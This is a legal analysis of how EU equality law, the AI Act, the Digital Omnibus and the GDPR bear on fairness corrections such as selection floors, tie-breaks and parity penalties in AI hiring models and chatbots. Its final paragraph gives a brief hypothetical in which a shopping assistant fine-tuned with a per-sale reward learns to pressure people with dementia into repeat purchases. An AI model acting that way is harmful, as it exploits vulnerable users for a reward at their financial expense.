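Disclosure has a similar drawback. If the vendor tells every customer about the floor, the disclosure answers the FTC's complaint about deception, but it also gives group A's lawyers and the Texas attorney general a public statement that the model takes race into account.

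The vendor has a better option if it can find out why the original model favors group A. If the cause is a criterion that does not predict job performance, as unpaid internships might be, the vendor can remove it for everyone and tell customers what it changed and why. The vendor could defend the change with the same evidence about job performance in both Chicago and Dallas, whatever the Office of Legal Counsel thinks of the motive. If the criterion does predict performance, the vendor does not have this option and must judge which of the two groups is more likely to sue and win.

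## When does EU equality law allow favouring a group?

Suppose the vendor in the last example also sells its hiring model to employers in Germany and the Netherlands. Neither *Ricci* nor the US executive orders apply there. An applicant from group A who loses an interview because of the floor would sue under a national statute that implements an EU directive. If the applicant shows facts that suggest discrimination, the employer has to prove that there was none. The employer could argue that the floor treated nobody worse on a protected ground, or that it was lawful positive action.

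### Which groups and activities the directives cover

Four directives matter most for AI models.

| Directive | Grounds | Fields |
|---|---|---|
| 2000/43 (Racial Equality) | Racial or ethnic origin | Work, training, education, social protection, health care, and goods and services, including housing |
| 2000/78 (Employment Equality) | Religion or belief, disability, age, sexual orientation | Work and vocational training |
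| 2006/54 | Sex | Work, pay and occupational pensions |
| 2004/113 | Sex | Goods and services, except education, media content and advertising |

Together the four directives protect all of these groups in hiring, but they leave large gaps for a general chatbot. The directives on goods and services may apply if it gives worse health advice to Roma users or to women, but none of the four applies if it gives worse advice to Muslim, gay, disabled or elderly users. The European Commission proposed in 2008 to close this gap, but every member state has to agree, and by 2025 they still had not. Some national laws go further. Germany's equality act, for example, also covers religion, disability, age and sexual identity in many everyday consumer contracts.

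Even for race and sex, it is uncertain whether a poor answer from a chatbot would count as discrimination, though refusing someone an account because of their race clearly would. A developer could argue that a chatbot's answers are media content, which Directive 2004/113 excludes, and the Court of Justice does not appear to have ruled on this. *Ein neues Gesetz für gestern* (Lorch and Streitbörger, 2026) describes a clearer case, in which a delivery company locked a Black driver out of his work account because its face recognition software failed to recognise him. The paper criticises Germany's draft reform of its equality act for ignoring algorithmic discrimination.

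The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights has a longer list of grounds. Article 20 guarantees equality before the law, Article 21 prohibits discrimination on any ground, and Article 23 requires equality between women and men while allowing "specific advantages" for the under-represented sex. But the Charter mainly binds EU institutions, and member states when they apply EU law. Since 2018 the Court of Justice has let people rely on Article 21 against private employers, but only in fields that EU law already covers, so the Charter does not help an elderly person who gets bad advice from a chatbot.

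### Why a good motive does not excuse direct discrimination

Direct discrimination does not require hostility. In *Feryn* (2008), a Belgian employer said publicly that he would not recruit immigrants because his customers did not want them in their homes. The Court of Justice held that this was direct discrimination, even though no rejected applicant had come forward. National law may let an equality body sue in such a case. An employer that announced a model designed to interview fewer men could therefore face a lawsuit before any man had applied.

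The Court also treats a well-meant preference as discrimination that needs an exception to be lawful. When it considered a German law that gave women preference for promotion, it first found that the law discriminated on grounds of sex, and only then asked whether an exception allowed it.

An employer can justify indirect discrimination but generally not direct discrimination, as Weerts, Kelly-Lyth and colleagues (2024) point out in *Unlawful Proxy Discrimination*, so to favour a group directly it generally needs one of the few exceptions written into the legislation. An employer may require a trait that is genuinely necessary for the job, such as an actor's sex for a particular role. Age has separate rules, and churches have their own exception, which the Court of Justice addressed in a ruling of March 17, 2026, listed in ISDC's *EU News Click Read 204*. A company may offer a service mainly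 to one sex if it has a legitimate aim and the restriction is necessary, which could cover a chatbot for women's health.

Accurate statistics do not justify unequal treatment either. Insurers used to charge men and women different premiums because women, on average, live longer and have fewer car accidents. Directive 2004/113 let member states keep allowing this if data supported it. In *Test-Achats* (2011), the EU Court of Justice struck down that exception because it could have lasted indefinitely, although the directive was meant to bring in equal premiums. The US Supreme Court had reached a similar result about pensions in *Manhart*. *The Neutrality Fallacy* (Weerts, Xenidis and colleagues, 2024) concludes that a model that adds points for a protected trait, with no causal link between the trait and the outcome, would almost certainly be unlawful, even if the points made its predictions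 more accurate.

### When a proxy counts as the trait

In *CHEZ* (2015), a Bulgarian electricity company had put its meters on poles at a height of six or seven metres in a mostly Roma district, too high for customers to read, but at about 1.7 metres elsewhere. The company said it did this because of tampering. A shopkeeper who was not Roma complained. The Court of Justice held that the practice was direct discrimination if the company had adopted or kept it for reasons relating to the ethnic origin of most people in the district. This applied even though the company had never asked anyone's ethnicity and the practice also affected people who were not Roma.

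The Court applied this reasoning to Danish housing policy in 2025. Danish law lets authorities sell or demolish public housing and end people's leases in poor neighbourhoods, but only if at least half the residents are "immigrants and their descendants from non-Western countries". The Court left the final decision to the Danish judges. *Race, Housing, and the Limits of EU Anti-Discrimination Law* (de Vries and Ganty, 2026) explains that the ruling nevertheless gave them very little room to deny that this was direct discrimination. The Racial Equality Directive can protect a group even if it is ethnically mixed. A higher risk of losing one's home is enough to count as worse treatment, even if nobody has been evicted yet.

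Group-blind use may therefore protect a developer less in Europe than in the United States, where the Supreme Court defines racial classification narrowly. Suppose a developer uses ethnic labels to train a hiring model to favour certain postcodes, because that raises the share of Roma applicants who get interviews. The finished model never receives anyone's ethnicity, but the developer adopted the preference for reasons relating to ethnicity. Under *CHEZ*, anyone who lost an interview as a result could argue that this was direct discrimination, including a Roma applicant who lives outside those postcodes. The Court of Justice has used this reasoning only against measures that harmed minorities, but its rulings on preferences for women suggest that it would apply the same definition to a measure meant to help.

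The Court still holds that a single fact, such as nationality or country of birth, cannot establish ethnic origin by itself. De Vries and Ganty call this a significant loophole, because people often discriminate on the basis of one fact, such as a surname.

People outside the group can also challenge neutral rules. Mondaq's *The European Court of Justice extends protection against discrimination by association* describes the case of an Italian metro worker who wanted fixed morning shifts to care for her severely disabled son. After that ruling, a parent in her position might challenge a hiring model that marks down applicants who can't work afternoons.

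### Can a private developer rely on positive action?

Under the directives, equal treatment "shall not prevent any Member State" from adopting measures to prevent or compensate for disadvantages linked to a protected ground. This permission is addressed to governments, and EU law doesn't generally require anyone to take such measures, apart from the duty to accommodate disabled workers. In *Bilka-Kaufhaus* (1986), the Court refused to make an employer design its pension scheme around the family responsibilities that kept women from qualifying.

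A private company therefore usually needs a national law that implements the permission. Germany's law allows suitable and proportionate measures to prevent or offset existing disadvantages, and it covers private employers. According to Weerts and colleagues, some countries require both public bodies and companies to take positive action, while others leave out the private sector. In those countries, a private employer that prefers women directly discriminates against men and has no defence under the directive.

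If a vendor sells one model across the EU, a preference that a German employer may be able to defend could be unlawful in another member state. As under *Weber* and *Johnson*, an employer has a better case if it sets the preference after examining its own workforce, because the size of the preference has to match the shortage of women.

### From *Kalanke* to *Lommers*

Five rulings between 1995 and 2002 set the main limits. All concern women working in the public sector and interpret a 1976 directive that the EU has since replaced. The current directives also allow positive action on grounds other than sex, but the Court has said very little about those.

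In *Kalanke v Bremen* (1995), the Court of Justice rejected a Bremen law that automatically gave a post to a woman over an equally qualified man if women held fewer than half the jobs in that pay bracket. Eckhard Kalanke had been passed over for a section manager's post in the city's parks department in favour of Heike Glißmann, a colleague whom a conciliation board had found equally qualified. The Court said that exceptions to an individual's right to equal treatment must be read strictly, and that giving women "absolute and unconditional priority" went beyond promoting equal opportunity. It also objected that the law aimed directly for equal numbers, which should come about only through equal opportunity.

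Two years later the Court considered a very similar law from North Rhine-Westphalia, but this one made an exception if reasons specific to an individual man tilted the balance in his favour. Hellmut Marschall, a teacher, had lost a promotion to an equally qualified woman. France and the United Kingdom argued that the exception would change nothing in a normal case. In *Marschall v Land Nordrhein-Westfalen* (1997), the Court upheld the law, provided that every man received an objective assessment that could override the preference and that the reasons for overriding it did not discriminate against women.

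In *Marschall*, the Court also explained why preferring a woman over an equally qualified man might be fair. It said that employers tend to choose the man because they expect women to interrupt their careers or to be less flexible about working hours, so equally qualified candidates don't have equal chances.

*Badeck and Others* (2000) is the most useful ruling for developers because it covers several measures. The case concerned a law in the state of Hesse to advance women in the public service. The Court upheld targets that varied by department and affected a decision only when candidates were equally qualified. It also let the state reserve half of certain training places for women, since men could still train in the private sector and take places that women left unfilled.

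Where women were under-represented, the Hesse law also required an office to interview either every woman who met the requirements for the post or at least as many women as men. Hesse's own state attorney objected that this was a strict quota and that men would lose out whenever there were too few interviews for everyone. The Court upheld the rule because an interview is only a chance to compete for the job and the office had first checked that the women were qualified.

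The Hesse law also changed how merit was judged. Experience gained by caring for a family counted if it was relevant to the job, and seniority counted only as far as it was relevant. Part-time work or parental leave could not be held against anyone. The Court noted that these criteria were worded neutrally, generally favoured women, and were "manifestly intended" to reduce inequality in practice. Nobody had challenged them in that case, but the Court soon confirmed that such criteria are legitimate if they are transparent and open to review.

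*Abrahamsson and Anderson* (2000) concerned a chair in hydrospheric science at the University of Göteborg. Sweden had created thirty professorships for which a sufficiently qualified woman had to be chosen over a better-qualified man, unless the difference between them was too great. Leif Anderson was clearly the stronger scientist, but the university appointed Elisabet Fogelqvist. The Court of Justice held that the rule was unlawful, even though it covered only a small number of posts, because nobody could say precisely how great a difference was too great, so the choice ultimately depended on sex. But the Court accepted a preference based on sex between candidates with "equivalent or substantially equivalent merits", as long as the employer assessed everyone individually.

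The last of the five rulings, *Lommers* (2002), concerned the Dutch agriculture ministry, where about a quarter of the staff were women. The ministry reserved its subsidised nursery places for them, except in emergencies. The Court recognised that this might reinforce the idea that childcare is women's work, but upheld the scheme because affordable places were scarce, many women were still on the waiting list, and fathers could look for a nursery elsewhere. However, the ministry had to admit men raising children alone on the same terms as women. Those fathers had the same problem the scheme was meant to solve, so excluding them would have been disproportionate.

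When filling a job, an employer may prefer a member of an under-represented group over someone of comparable merit, but the preference cannot be automatic, and the employer must consider each candidate's circumstances. The EU's 2022 directive on women on company boards contains much the same rule. The Court gives employers more freedom to favour a group when offering training, interviews or childcare, which improve someone's chances without giving them a job.

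EU equality law leaves less room for compensation that comes too late to remove an obstacle, such as extra money at retirement for women who met barriers during their careers. In May 2025 the Court of Justice ruled for two Spanish fathers who had to meet extra conditions to receive a pension supplement, according to Agence Europe's *Court of Justice of EU clarifies principle of equal treatment*. *Positive action for women in European Union pension systems* (2026) places that ruling in a long line of cases against special pension advantages for women.

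### Testing four training objectives

In the hiring example, suppose group A is men and group B is women, women are under-represented in the occupation, and the country's law lets private employers take positive action. Without a correction, the model gives 72 of the 100 interviews to men.

With the floor, 65 men and 35 women get interviews. If these were job offers, the floor would probably be unlawful. Training raises the bonus for women until the floor is met, however large the difference in merit becomes, and the Court found the same defect in the Swedish rule.

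But these are interviews, and Hesse guaranteed women more than 35 in 100. An employer could cite *Badeck* if it first checked that all the women met the requirements for the job and then chose on merit among the people it interviewed. The argument could fail because the Court described the Hesse rule as applying where men and women had equal qualifications, and a judge could hold that a lower score from the model means a lower qualification. If the groups were ethnic, the employer would also be asking the Court to extend these cases to ethnicity, where it has not tested them.

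Weerts and colleagues suggest a **tie-break** that treats two candidates as equal if their scores differ by no more than, say, 0.05, and then prefers the one from the under-represented group. In the example, the strongest man who loses his interview has a predicted 52% chance of doing well, and the weakest woman who gains one has a 48% chance. All seven exchanges are therefore within the permitted range, and the tie-break could produce the same list as the floor. With a different pool of applicants, the floor might need a bonus of twenty points, but the tie-break would still allow no more than five.

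A judge would still have to decide whether five points is a small enough difference in merit. The best evidence would be the model's error. If people who scored 48 and people who scored 52 turned out to perform equally well, the difference in score would give little reason to rank one above the other. The employer would also need someone to review the seven men individually, with the authority to restore an interview. If the software applies the tie-break without review, the preference is automatic, as it was in Bremen. The legal scholar Philipp Hacker has stressed that such a review has to be effective, so a recruiter who approves every list in ten seconds would not be enough.

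A **parity penalty** is a gap penalty on selection rates. A strong enough penalty moves twelve interviews, so that men get 60 and women get 40, in proportion to their shares of the applicants. If the share of qualified applicants really differs between the two groups, the model can equalise selection rates only by treating people with similar prospects differently. Weerts and colleagues call the result a hidden quota. Penalties on differences in error rates have the same problem. With no limit on differences in merit and no individual review, a parity penalty in hiring has little chance of qualifying as positive action.

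The dating app Breeze asked the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights whether it could adjust its algorithm so that dark-skinned and non-Dutch users were recommended as often as everyone else. The Institute replied that this would not be preferential treatment and that Breeze was obliged to act. Breeze's algorithm had been amplifying its users' prejudices, and the opinion shows that equal rates can be a reasonable goal where there was no good reason to think the original ranking was correct. An employer should not rely heavily on this opinion, because the Institute's opinions do not bind courts and a dating app doesn't rank people by merit.

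Better training examples made the health chatbot from earlier more accurate for group B. Nobody in group A received worse advice, so there was no less favourable treatment to justify as positive action. Weerts and colleagues make this argument about oversampling, which means training the model on more examples from a group it serves badly.

Adding training data to help one group can also have side effects. If a type of cancer is more common in women and a developer adds many more women to the training data, cancer will be overrepresented in the data and the model may overestimate the risk for everybody. The developer has to check afterwards that group A's results have not got worse.

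The finished chatbot may be allowed to take a user's sex into account. Heart disease can cause different symptoms in women, and a model that accounts for this can advise both sexes better. The insurers in *Test-Achats*, by contrast, used sex in place of facts about the individual and charged people more because of it.

### Do biased models discriminate directly?

Lawyers at first treated algorithmic bias in the EU mainly as indirect discrimination, as Hacker did in an influential 2018 article. This classification lets the user of a biased model try to justify using it, for instance by showing that its predictions are accurate and that no milder method would work.

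In *Directly Discriminatory Algorithms* (2022), Jeremias Adams-Prassl, Reuben Binns and Aislinn Kelly-Lyth argue that this approach is too narrow and that some common kinds of bias are direct discrimination. A model might rely on something inseparable from a protected trait, as pregnancy is from sex. Or it might learn from decisions in which managers gave women lower ratings, and so continue the managers' direct discrimination. If this argument is right, the employer cannot defend such a model by showing that it works well.

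The difficult cases involve proxies that match a trait imperfectly. Weerts, Kelly-Lyth and colleagues propose two conditions for direct discrimination: the model must have information that can stand in for the trait, and it must use that information as a proxy. The first condition will often be met, because a language model can usually infer an applicant's sex from a CV, as the experiments described earlier showed. Checking the second requires examining how the model reaches its scores.

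This theory gives a developer a stronger reason to remove bias, because leaving it in place could be unlawful whatever the business case. But if a model discriminates directly when it uses proxies to score women lower, it presumably also does so when a developer trains it to use proxies to score them higher. A developer who accepts the theory therefore needs to remove the faulty proxy, because adding a second one that favours women would leave two grounds for complaint.

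Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Chris Russell want the law to require more. They criticise fairness measures that treat past decisions as the standard of accuracy, because a model can satisfy these measures by copying past inequality. They argue that in fields such as employment, where discrimination is well documented, a company's failure to correct its model should be enough for an initial case against it.

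*The Neutrality Fallacy* focuses on developers who correct biased models. If every correction counts as positive action, a company faces liability for leaving a biased model alone and strict limits on fixing it. Weerts and colleagues argue, much as Kim does about US law, that a correction is a preference only if the original model was neutral, and often it was not. For example, if a model's ratings measured women's merit badly, correcting them does not give women preferential treatment.

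Weerts and colleagues' argument depends heavily on evidence of why women scored lower. Training data alone can't show whether managers were biased or women had been denied the experience the job requires. In the second case, the gap reflects a real difference in qualifications, however unfair its origin, and closing it may be positive action. A parity penalty can't distinguish between these causes and could easily overcorrect. Weerts and colleagues prefer to change what the model predicts or collect better data, and they would expect a developer to support the change with research on the particular bias.

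Adams-Prassl and his colleagues are persuasive about measurement errors and differences in accuracy. They are less reassuring about a floor, since few developers could prove that mismeasurement explains the whole gap. The Court of Justice has not ruled on any of these theories. The Danish housing case helps them a little, because the Court accepted that a combination of birthplace, nationality and parents' origins can amount to ethnic origin. But the Danish parliament had written that combination into a statute, and a similar one would be much harder to find among the millions of numbers inside a model.

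### How the EU and US tests compare

| What the employer does | EU law | Title VII |
|---|---|---|
| Chooses relevant, neutral criteria because they help a group | Allowed if they are transparent and open to review | Probably allowed before selection begins; the Office of Legal Counsel disagrees |
| Prefers one of two nearly equal candidates | Allowed where national law permits it, with individual assessment | Allowed under a valid plan in *Johnson*, but less certain now |
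| Uses separate cutoffs for each group | Perhaps, as a narrow tie-break | Prohibited for employment tests |
| Reserves half of the training places | Allowed in *Badeck* | Allowed in *Weber*, but less certain now |
| Acts without a statute that permits preferences | Usually unlawful if it prefers a group | Allowed under a valid plan in *Weber* |

The older American cases closely resemble the European ones. Diane Joyce, who was promoted in *Johnson* despite a slightly lower interview score, would probably also meet the European requirement of comparable merit. Kaiser's reserved training places in *Weber* are similar to those in Hesse.

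The EU permission for positive action is in the treaties, the Charter and the directives, so the Court of Justice can narrow it but can hardly abolish it. The American permission comes mostly from how the Supreme Court read Title VII in 1979 and 1987, and the present Court could read it differently. EU law also has no counterpart to *Ricci*'s "strong basis in evidence" standard. A European employer that withdraws interview invitations because too few women were on the list would have to satisfy the ordinary rules on positive action, and would by then struggle to show that it had assessed each candidate individually.

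European law is sometimes stricter than American law. A private American employer can adopt an affirmative action plan without a state law authorising it, while a European employer usually needs a national law that does so. *CHEZ* also goes further than most American cases in treating a proxy for a protected trait as the trait itself.

The chance of being sued may well be lower in Europe. In a report on 2021 to 2025, the European Commission admits that giving people effective ways to enforce their rights under the two directives of 2000 remains "a considerable challenge".

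EU and US law differ most clearly on neutral criteria. Suppose an engineer writes, "We stopped giving credit for unbroken employment because it kept out women with children and doesn't predict performance." Under EU law, the employer could use that message to show that it had followed *Badeck*. In the United States, the part about performance would help the employer, but a rejected man's lawyer would use the part about women against it.

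## What do the EU AI Act and data protection law require of a developer?

Equality law mostly applies after someone has lost a job, a loan or a flat. The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, applies earlier. It sets rules for how the makers of certain AI systems choose their data, look for bias and record what they did before they sell the product. According to Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the current text, the Act covers a Californian vendor that sells in the EU or whose system produces output that people use there. The Act does not cover testing and development before a product goes on the market, so a training run with a floor breaks none of its rules until the vendor sells the model or puts it to use.

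The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, has no such exemption. It applies as soon as a developer handles real people's data.

### What the Digital Omnibus changed

The AI Act's heaviest duties apply to high-risk systems. A system is high-risk if it does a listed sensitive job, such as ranking job applicants, scoring borrowers or selecting students, or if it is a safety component of certain regulated products, such as medical devices. The duties for the listed jobs were due to start in August 2026. A week before they were due to start, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them because the technical standards and the national authorities were not ready.

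| Rule | Applies from |
|---|---|
| Bans, including the one on exploiting vulnerable people | February 2, 2025 |
| Duties for general-purpose models | August 2, 2025 |
| New rule on using sensitive data to correct bias | July 27, 2026 |
| High-risk duties for hiring, credit, education and similar uses | December 2, 2027 |
| High-risk duties for AI in regulated products | August 2, 2028 |

A hiring model that goes on sale before December 2027 does not have to meet the high-risk duties unless its design later changes significantly. (Systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030 in any case.) This exemption gives vendors a reason to leave a biased model alone, because redesigning it in 2028 to remove the bias may make all the high-risk duties apply. It is unclear whether fine-tuning with a new objective counts as a significant design change, but a vendor planning a correction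 has a good reason to finish it before December 2027.

### When does a fine-tuner become the provider?

Most duties fall on the provider, the company that develops a system, or has someone develop it, and then sells or uses it under its own name. A company can become the provider of somebody else's system by putting its own brand on a high-risk system, substantially modifying one, or giving an ordinary system a high-risk purpose.

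The last route applies to many companies that don't think of themselves as AI developers. Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high-risk AI system* (2026) gives the example of building an agent to sift CVs. An employer that fine-tunes a general chatbot for this purpose becomes the provider of a high-risk system, however little training it does. In draft guidelines from May 2026, the European Commission took the view that human involvement, such as a recruiter's, does not affect whether a system is high-risk.

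A substantial modification is a change that the provider did not plan for in its original assessment and that either affects the system's compliance with the high-risk requirements or alters its intended purpose. Suppose an employer licenses the hiring model from the earlier example and pays a consultant to add the floor for group B. The purpose stays the same, but the floor changes who gets interviews, probably changes the model's accuracy for both groups, and outdates the vendor's bias tests. The employer would have trouble arguing that none of this affects compliance, and could well become the provider. It would have a much better argument if the vendor had planned for and assessed such retraining in advance. Under Colorado's new law, by contrast, the only test is whether the intended use changes.

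CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), a report from a Brussels think tank, notes that the Commission was still writing guidelines on substantial modification in June. Until they appear, a contract that names the provider will not settle which company has that role, because the role depends on what each company does.

When a fine-tuner replaces the original provider of a particular system, the Omnibus requires the original provider to supply technical documentation, disclose known limitations and failures, and give the new provider enough access to test the system. The original provider can avoid these duties by clearly stating that customers may not turn its product into a high-risk system. The maker of a general chatbot might do so, and an employer that fine-tuned the chatbot anyway would then have to meet all of a provider's duties with little of the information it needs.

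The test is different for general-purpose models, such as the large language models behind chatbots. In its July 2025 guidelines, the Commission said that a company that modifies such a model becomes its provider if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. If the company can't find out the original figure, it uses a third of the Commission's general threshold, which is 10²³ operations for an ordinary general-purpose model and 10²⁵ for one in the most powerful class.

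Very little fine-tuning comes close to the compute threshold. If the original model was trained with 3 × 10²⁵ operations, the threshold is a third of that, or 10²⁵. Fine-tuning a model of 100 billion parameters on 100 million tokens (a token is a word or part of one) takes roughly 6 × 10¹⁹ operations, about 170,000 times fewer. A company that does exceed the threshold has to document only its own modification. The threshold does not affect whether a system is high-risk, so the employer with the CV-sifting chatbot can be the provider of a high-risk system without being the provider of the model inside it.

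### The bias duties for a hiring model

From December 2027, Article 10 of the EU AI Act will require the provider of a new hiring model to examine its data sets for biases that are likely to endanger health and safety, harm fundamental rights or lead to discrimination that EU law prohibits. The Article places particular emphasis on feedback loops. For example, if a model mostly picks people from group A, and the provider trains the next version on those people's careers, that version learns almost nothing about group B.

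The provider must then take "appropriate measures to detect, prevent and mitigate" the biases it finds. The Act doesn't prescribe a method or set a numerical threshold like the four-fifths rule. It requires data that are relevant, sufficiently representative and as free of errors as possible, with suitable statistical properties for the groups on whom deployers will use the system. Manager ratings that undervalue group B are arguably errors in the data, so removing or correcting them is the most natural way to comply.

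Article 10 regulates data sets, whereas a floor is part of the training objective. Article 9's duty to manage risks covers the whole system. The provider must identify foreseeable risks to fundamental rights, reduce them through design where feasible, and test the system against measures and thresholds it chose beforehand. The provider must also consider whether the system is likely to harm people under 18 or other vulnerable groups. The Act allows some risk to remain if the provider can judge it acceptable, so it does not require a model without any disparity.

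Article 15 separately requires a high-risk system to be accurate enough for its purpose, and the provider must declare how accurate it is. Where appropriate, the instructions must also describe how well the system performs for specific groups. The Act doesn't require equal accuracy across groups, but disclosure gives vendors a reason to reduce the differences. If a model wrongly rejects 30% of the good candidates from group B and 15% of those from group A, the vendor will probably want to fix this before having to tell customers.

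The technical file may matter most to a developer with a group welfare constraint. In it, the developer must explain the main design choices, including assumptions about the groups the system will be used on, and state what the system is "designed to optimise for". The developer therefore can't leave a floor out of the file. National equality bodies, which help people bring discrimination claims, can obtain such documents if they need them for their work. Since the Omnibus, they have to ask the national authority that supervises AI products (amended Article 77, in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). *AI Omnibus analysis* (2026), from the digital rights network EDRi, lists this access among the safeguards that the EU weakened or complicated. Even so, a rejected man in Germany may eventually find it easier to learn about the floor than an American plaintiff who has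 to litigate to get the training records.

Article 27 also requires some deployers to assess the effect on fundamental rights before they first use a high-risk system. It applies to public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and companies that use AI to assess credit or to price life and health insurance. A city that uses the model for hiring must therefore do the assessment, but an ordinary private employer does not have to. The city must describe which groups the model is likely to affect, how it could harm them, who will oversee the model, and what the city will do if harm occurs.

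The Commission published a draft form for these assessments in November 2026. Uuk (2026) reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that comments are open until January 15, 2027, and that deployers will have to use the final version and send the results to the supervising authority. Deployers may reuse parts of the privacy assessment that the GDPR already requires. EDRi worries that this could narrow the new assessments to privacy. That is a fair concern where discrimination is at issue, because a model can handle everyone's data properly and still rank women too low.

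### What the largest models must do about discrimination

Providers of general-purpose models generally have to document how they trained them, including any methods they used to detect bias in the data. A provider that releases a model under a free and open-source licence is exempt from this duty unless the model poses systemic risk. Under Article 55, providers of models that pose systemic risk must also evaluate them, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations.

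Most developers show compliance through the Code of Practice, a voluntary document from July 2025. Its safety chapter requires signatories to assess four risks in every case: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Discrimination is instead in a longer list of risks that signatories should consider when looking for others, and "discriminatory bias" is among the model tendencies they should take into account. A developer that considers discrimination and reasonably concludes that its model poses no systemic risk of it has done what the chapter requires.

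A risk is systemic only if it comes from the model's advanced capabilities and could spread widely enough to have a significant effect in the EU. A chatbot that marks down Roma names could meet that test if thousands of employers build hiring tools on it, because all the tools would inherit the same bias. The developer would then have to measure and reduce that bias, but the Code does not require it to give Roma applicants extra weight. The Commission also seems focused on other issues. According to Uuk, it has recently been asking OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents.

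### Can a developer use race, health or religion data?

A developer usually needs data on who belongs to an ethnic minority to find out whether a model disadvantages that group. Article 9 of the GDPR generally prohibits the use of such data. Its list of special categories, which the Future of Life Institute's *Article 4a* reproduces, covers race and ethnicity, health, genetic data, religion and other beliefs, political views, union membership, sex life, sexual orientation, and biometric data that identify a person. Data about a disability is normally health data. Sex and age are not on the list, so a developer can usually check for bias against women under the GDPR's ordinary rules.

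In 2022, the Court of Justice held that the ban in Article 9 also covers data that reveal a listed trait indirectly. The case concerned ethics declarations in which Lithuanian officials had to name their partners. A vendor that infers applicants' ethnicity from their surnames is therefore probably handling special-category data.

One exception is explicit consent, but it works badly in hiring because applicants may fear that they won't get the job if they refuse. Another exception, Article 9(2)(g), allows processing for reasons of substantial public interest if EU or national law provides for it with suitable safeguards. Article 4a of the AI Act, which the Omnibus added, is meant to be such a law. In the preamble, the EU declares that detecting and correcting bias is a substantial public interest.

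The original Act allowed only providers of high-risk systems to use sensitive data to look for bias. Article 4a extends this permission to deployers of those systems, and to providers and deployers of all other AI systems and models, including ordinary chatbots. The Commission had proposed letting these added groups use sensitive data whenever this was "necessary". The EU's data protection authorities asked for a stricter test in January 2026, according to Mondaq's *EDPB EDPS issue joint opinion on simplifying AI rule implementation*, and the final text requires that the processing be strictly necessary. For the added groups, the bias must also be likely to affect health or safety, harm fundamental rights or lead to prohibited discrimination. Article 4a does not oblige them to look for such bias.

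Suppose the vendor suspects that its hiring model disadvantages applicants of Turkish origin. Article 4a lets it use ethnicity data only if other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be effective for detecting the bias. It should therefore begin with a swap test on invented CVs, changing German names to Turkish ones. But a swap test finds only bias triggered by the name. If the model gives lower scores to people with degrees from Turkish universities, the vendor may need to know the ethnicity of real applicants, and it has to record why other data would not be enough.

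The vendor must then replace names with codes, limit reuse, log who sees the data, and delete it once the vendor has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first. Deleting the data makes it harder to check later whether the bias has returned. The vendor should at least keep the statistical results, which it may need as evidence if someone sues.

The most awkward condition is that no other party may receive or access the data, because the employer has the applicants while the vendor has the model. An employer that sends its ethnicity records to the vendor may break this rule, though it could argue that a contractor acting strictly on its instructions is not another party. Under the wider permission, the employer can now avoid the problem by running the test itself and sending the vendor only the totals.

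Article 4a seems to fit a model that uses ethnicity only in training much better than one that receives each applicant's ethnicity. In the first case, the vendor can use ethnicity labels to find and correct the bias, then delete the labels. Separate cutoffs for ethnic groups would require a label for every new applicant for as long as the employer uses the model. That is hard to reconcile with a permission that ends once the vendor has corrected the bias. EU privacy law therefore discourages separate ethnic cutoffs, the most accurate way of meeting a selection floor, as section 703(l) of Title VII does in the United States. It does not discourage separate cutoffs for men and women in this way, because Article 9 of the GDPR does not cover sex.

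Article 5 of the AI Act bans systems that infer an individual's race, religion or sexual orientation from biometric data such as their face. The ban does not cover labelling lawfully acquired biometric data sets, so a developer can still sort training photographs by skin colour to check that a face recognition system works for everyone. The developer still needs a legal basis under the GDPR if the labels are special-category data.

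The Commission has also proposed to amend the GDPR. Digital Watch's *Proposed GDPR changes target AI development* describes a new ground for processing some sensitive data in AI systems when removing the data isn't feasible. The proposal is separate from the Omnibus that became law in July, and a developer should not rely on it unless the EU adopts it.

### Does a duty to mitigate bias authorise a preference?

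A vendor could argue that the AI Act makes its floor lawful. Article 10 will require the vendor to mitigate bias, the legislature has called bias correction a substantial public interest, and a floor is one way to correct bias. The argument has some appeal because a private company in the EU normally needs a law that supports positive action before taking it, and the AI Act could be that law.

But the Act defines these biases partly by reference to discrimination that EU law prohibits. If the floor directly discriminates against men, the corrected model has the kind of bias that Article 10 requires the vendor to prevent. The declaration of public interest supports the use of sensitive data but does not cover how a company may treat applicants. The legislature also stated in the original preamble that classifying a system as high-risk does not make its use lawful under other EU rules. The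 EU's 2022 directive on company boards sets out conditions for companies to prefer the under-represented sex, but Article 10 contains no comparable provision.

The Charter of Fundamental Rights, which ranks above the Act, supports the same conclusion. If "appropriate measures" can be read in two ways, a judge must prefer the reading that respects equal treatment. Mitigation therefore almost certainly has to stay within equality law, including its limits on positive action. The Court of Justice has, unsurprisingly, not ruled on this yet, because the duty does not apply until December 2027.

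The duty still helps a developer who corrects a fault. Suppose the vendor stops giving credit for unbroken employment, and some men who lose interviews as a result claim indirect discrimination. The vendor can cite Article 10 as a legitimate aim and its examination of the data as evidence that the change was necessary. The engineer's message about women with children, which would be risky in an American court, is close to what the technical file requires.

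The Act is less useful to a vendor that finds a gap in selection rates it can't explain. A gap between rates of 12% and 7% does not by itself show a bias that leads to prohibited discrimination, because the criteria behind it may be justified. The vendor could collect better data, narrow the uses it recommends, or disclose that the model performs worse for group B. If the remaining risk is still unacceptable, the vendor should not sell the model. The Act contains no provision that lets the vendor add points for group B until the rates look right, though an employer may be able to use a tie-break if national law allows positive action.

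### The ban on exploiting vulnerable people

Article 5(1)(b) of the Act obliges developers to think about particular groups. It bans AI systems that exploit a person's or group's vulnerability due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation. The ban applies only if the system materially distorts someone's behaviour in a way that causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm to them or another person. It has been in force since February 2025 and covers every AI system, including general chatbots.

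The AI Act's ban on exploiting people's vulnerabilities applies if distorting their behaviour is either the objective or the effect, so a company can break it without meaning to. For example, a developer might fine-tune a shopping assistant with a reward for each sale. If people with dementia often agree to buy the same thing again when asked twice, the model learns to ask twice. Nobody wrote that rule, but if customers lose their savings, the assistant may well fall under the ban.

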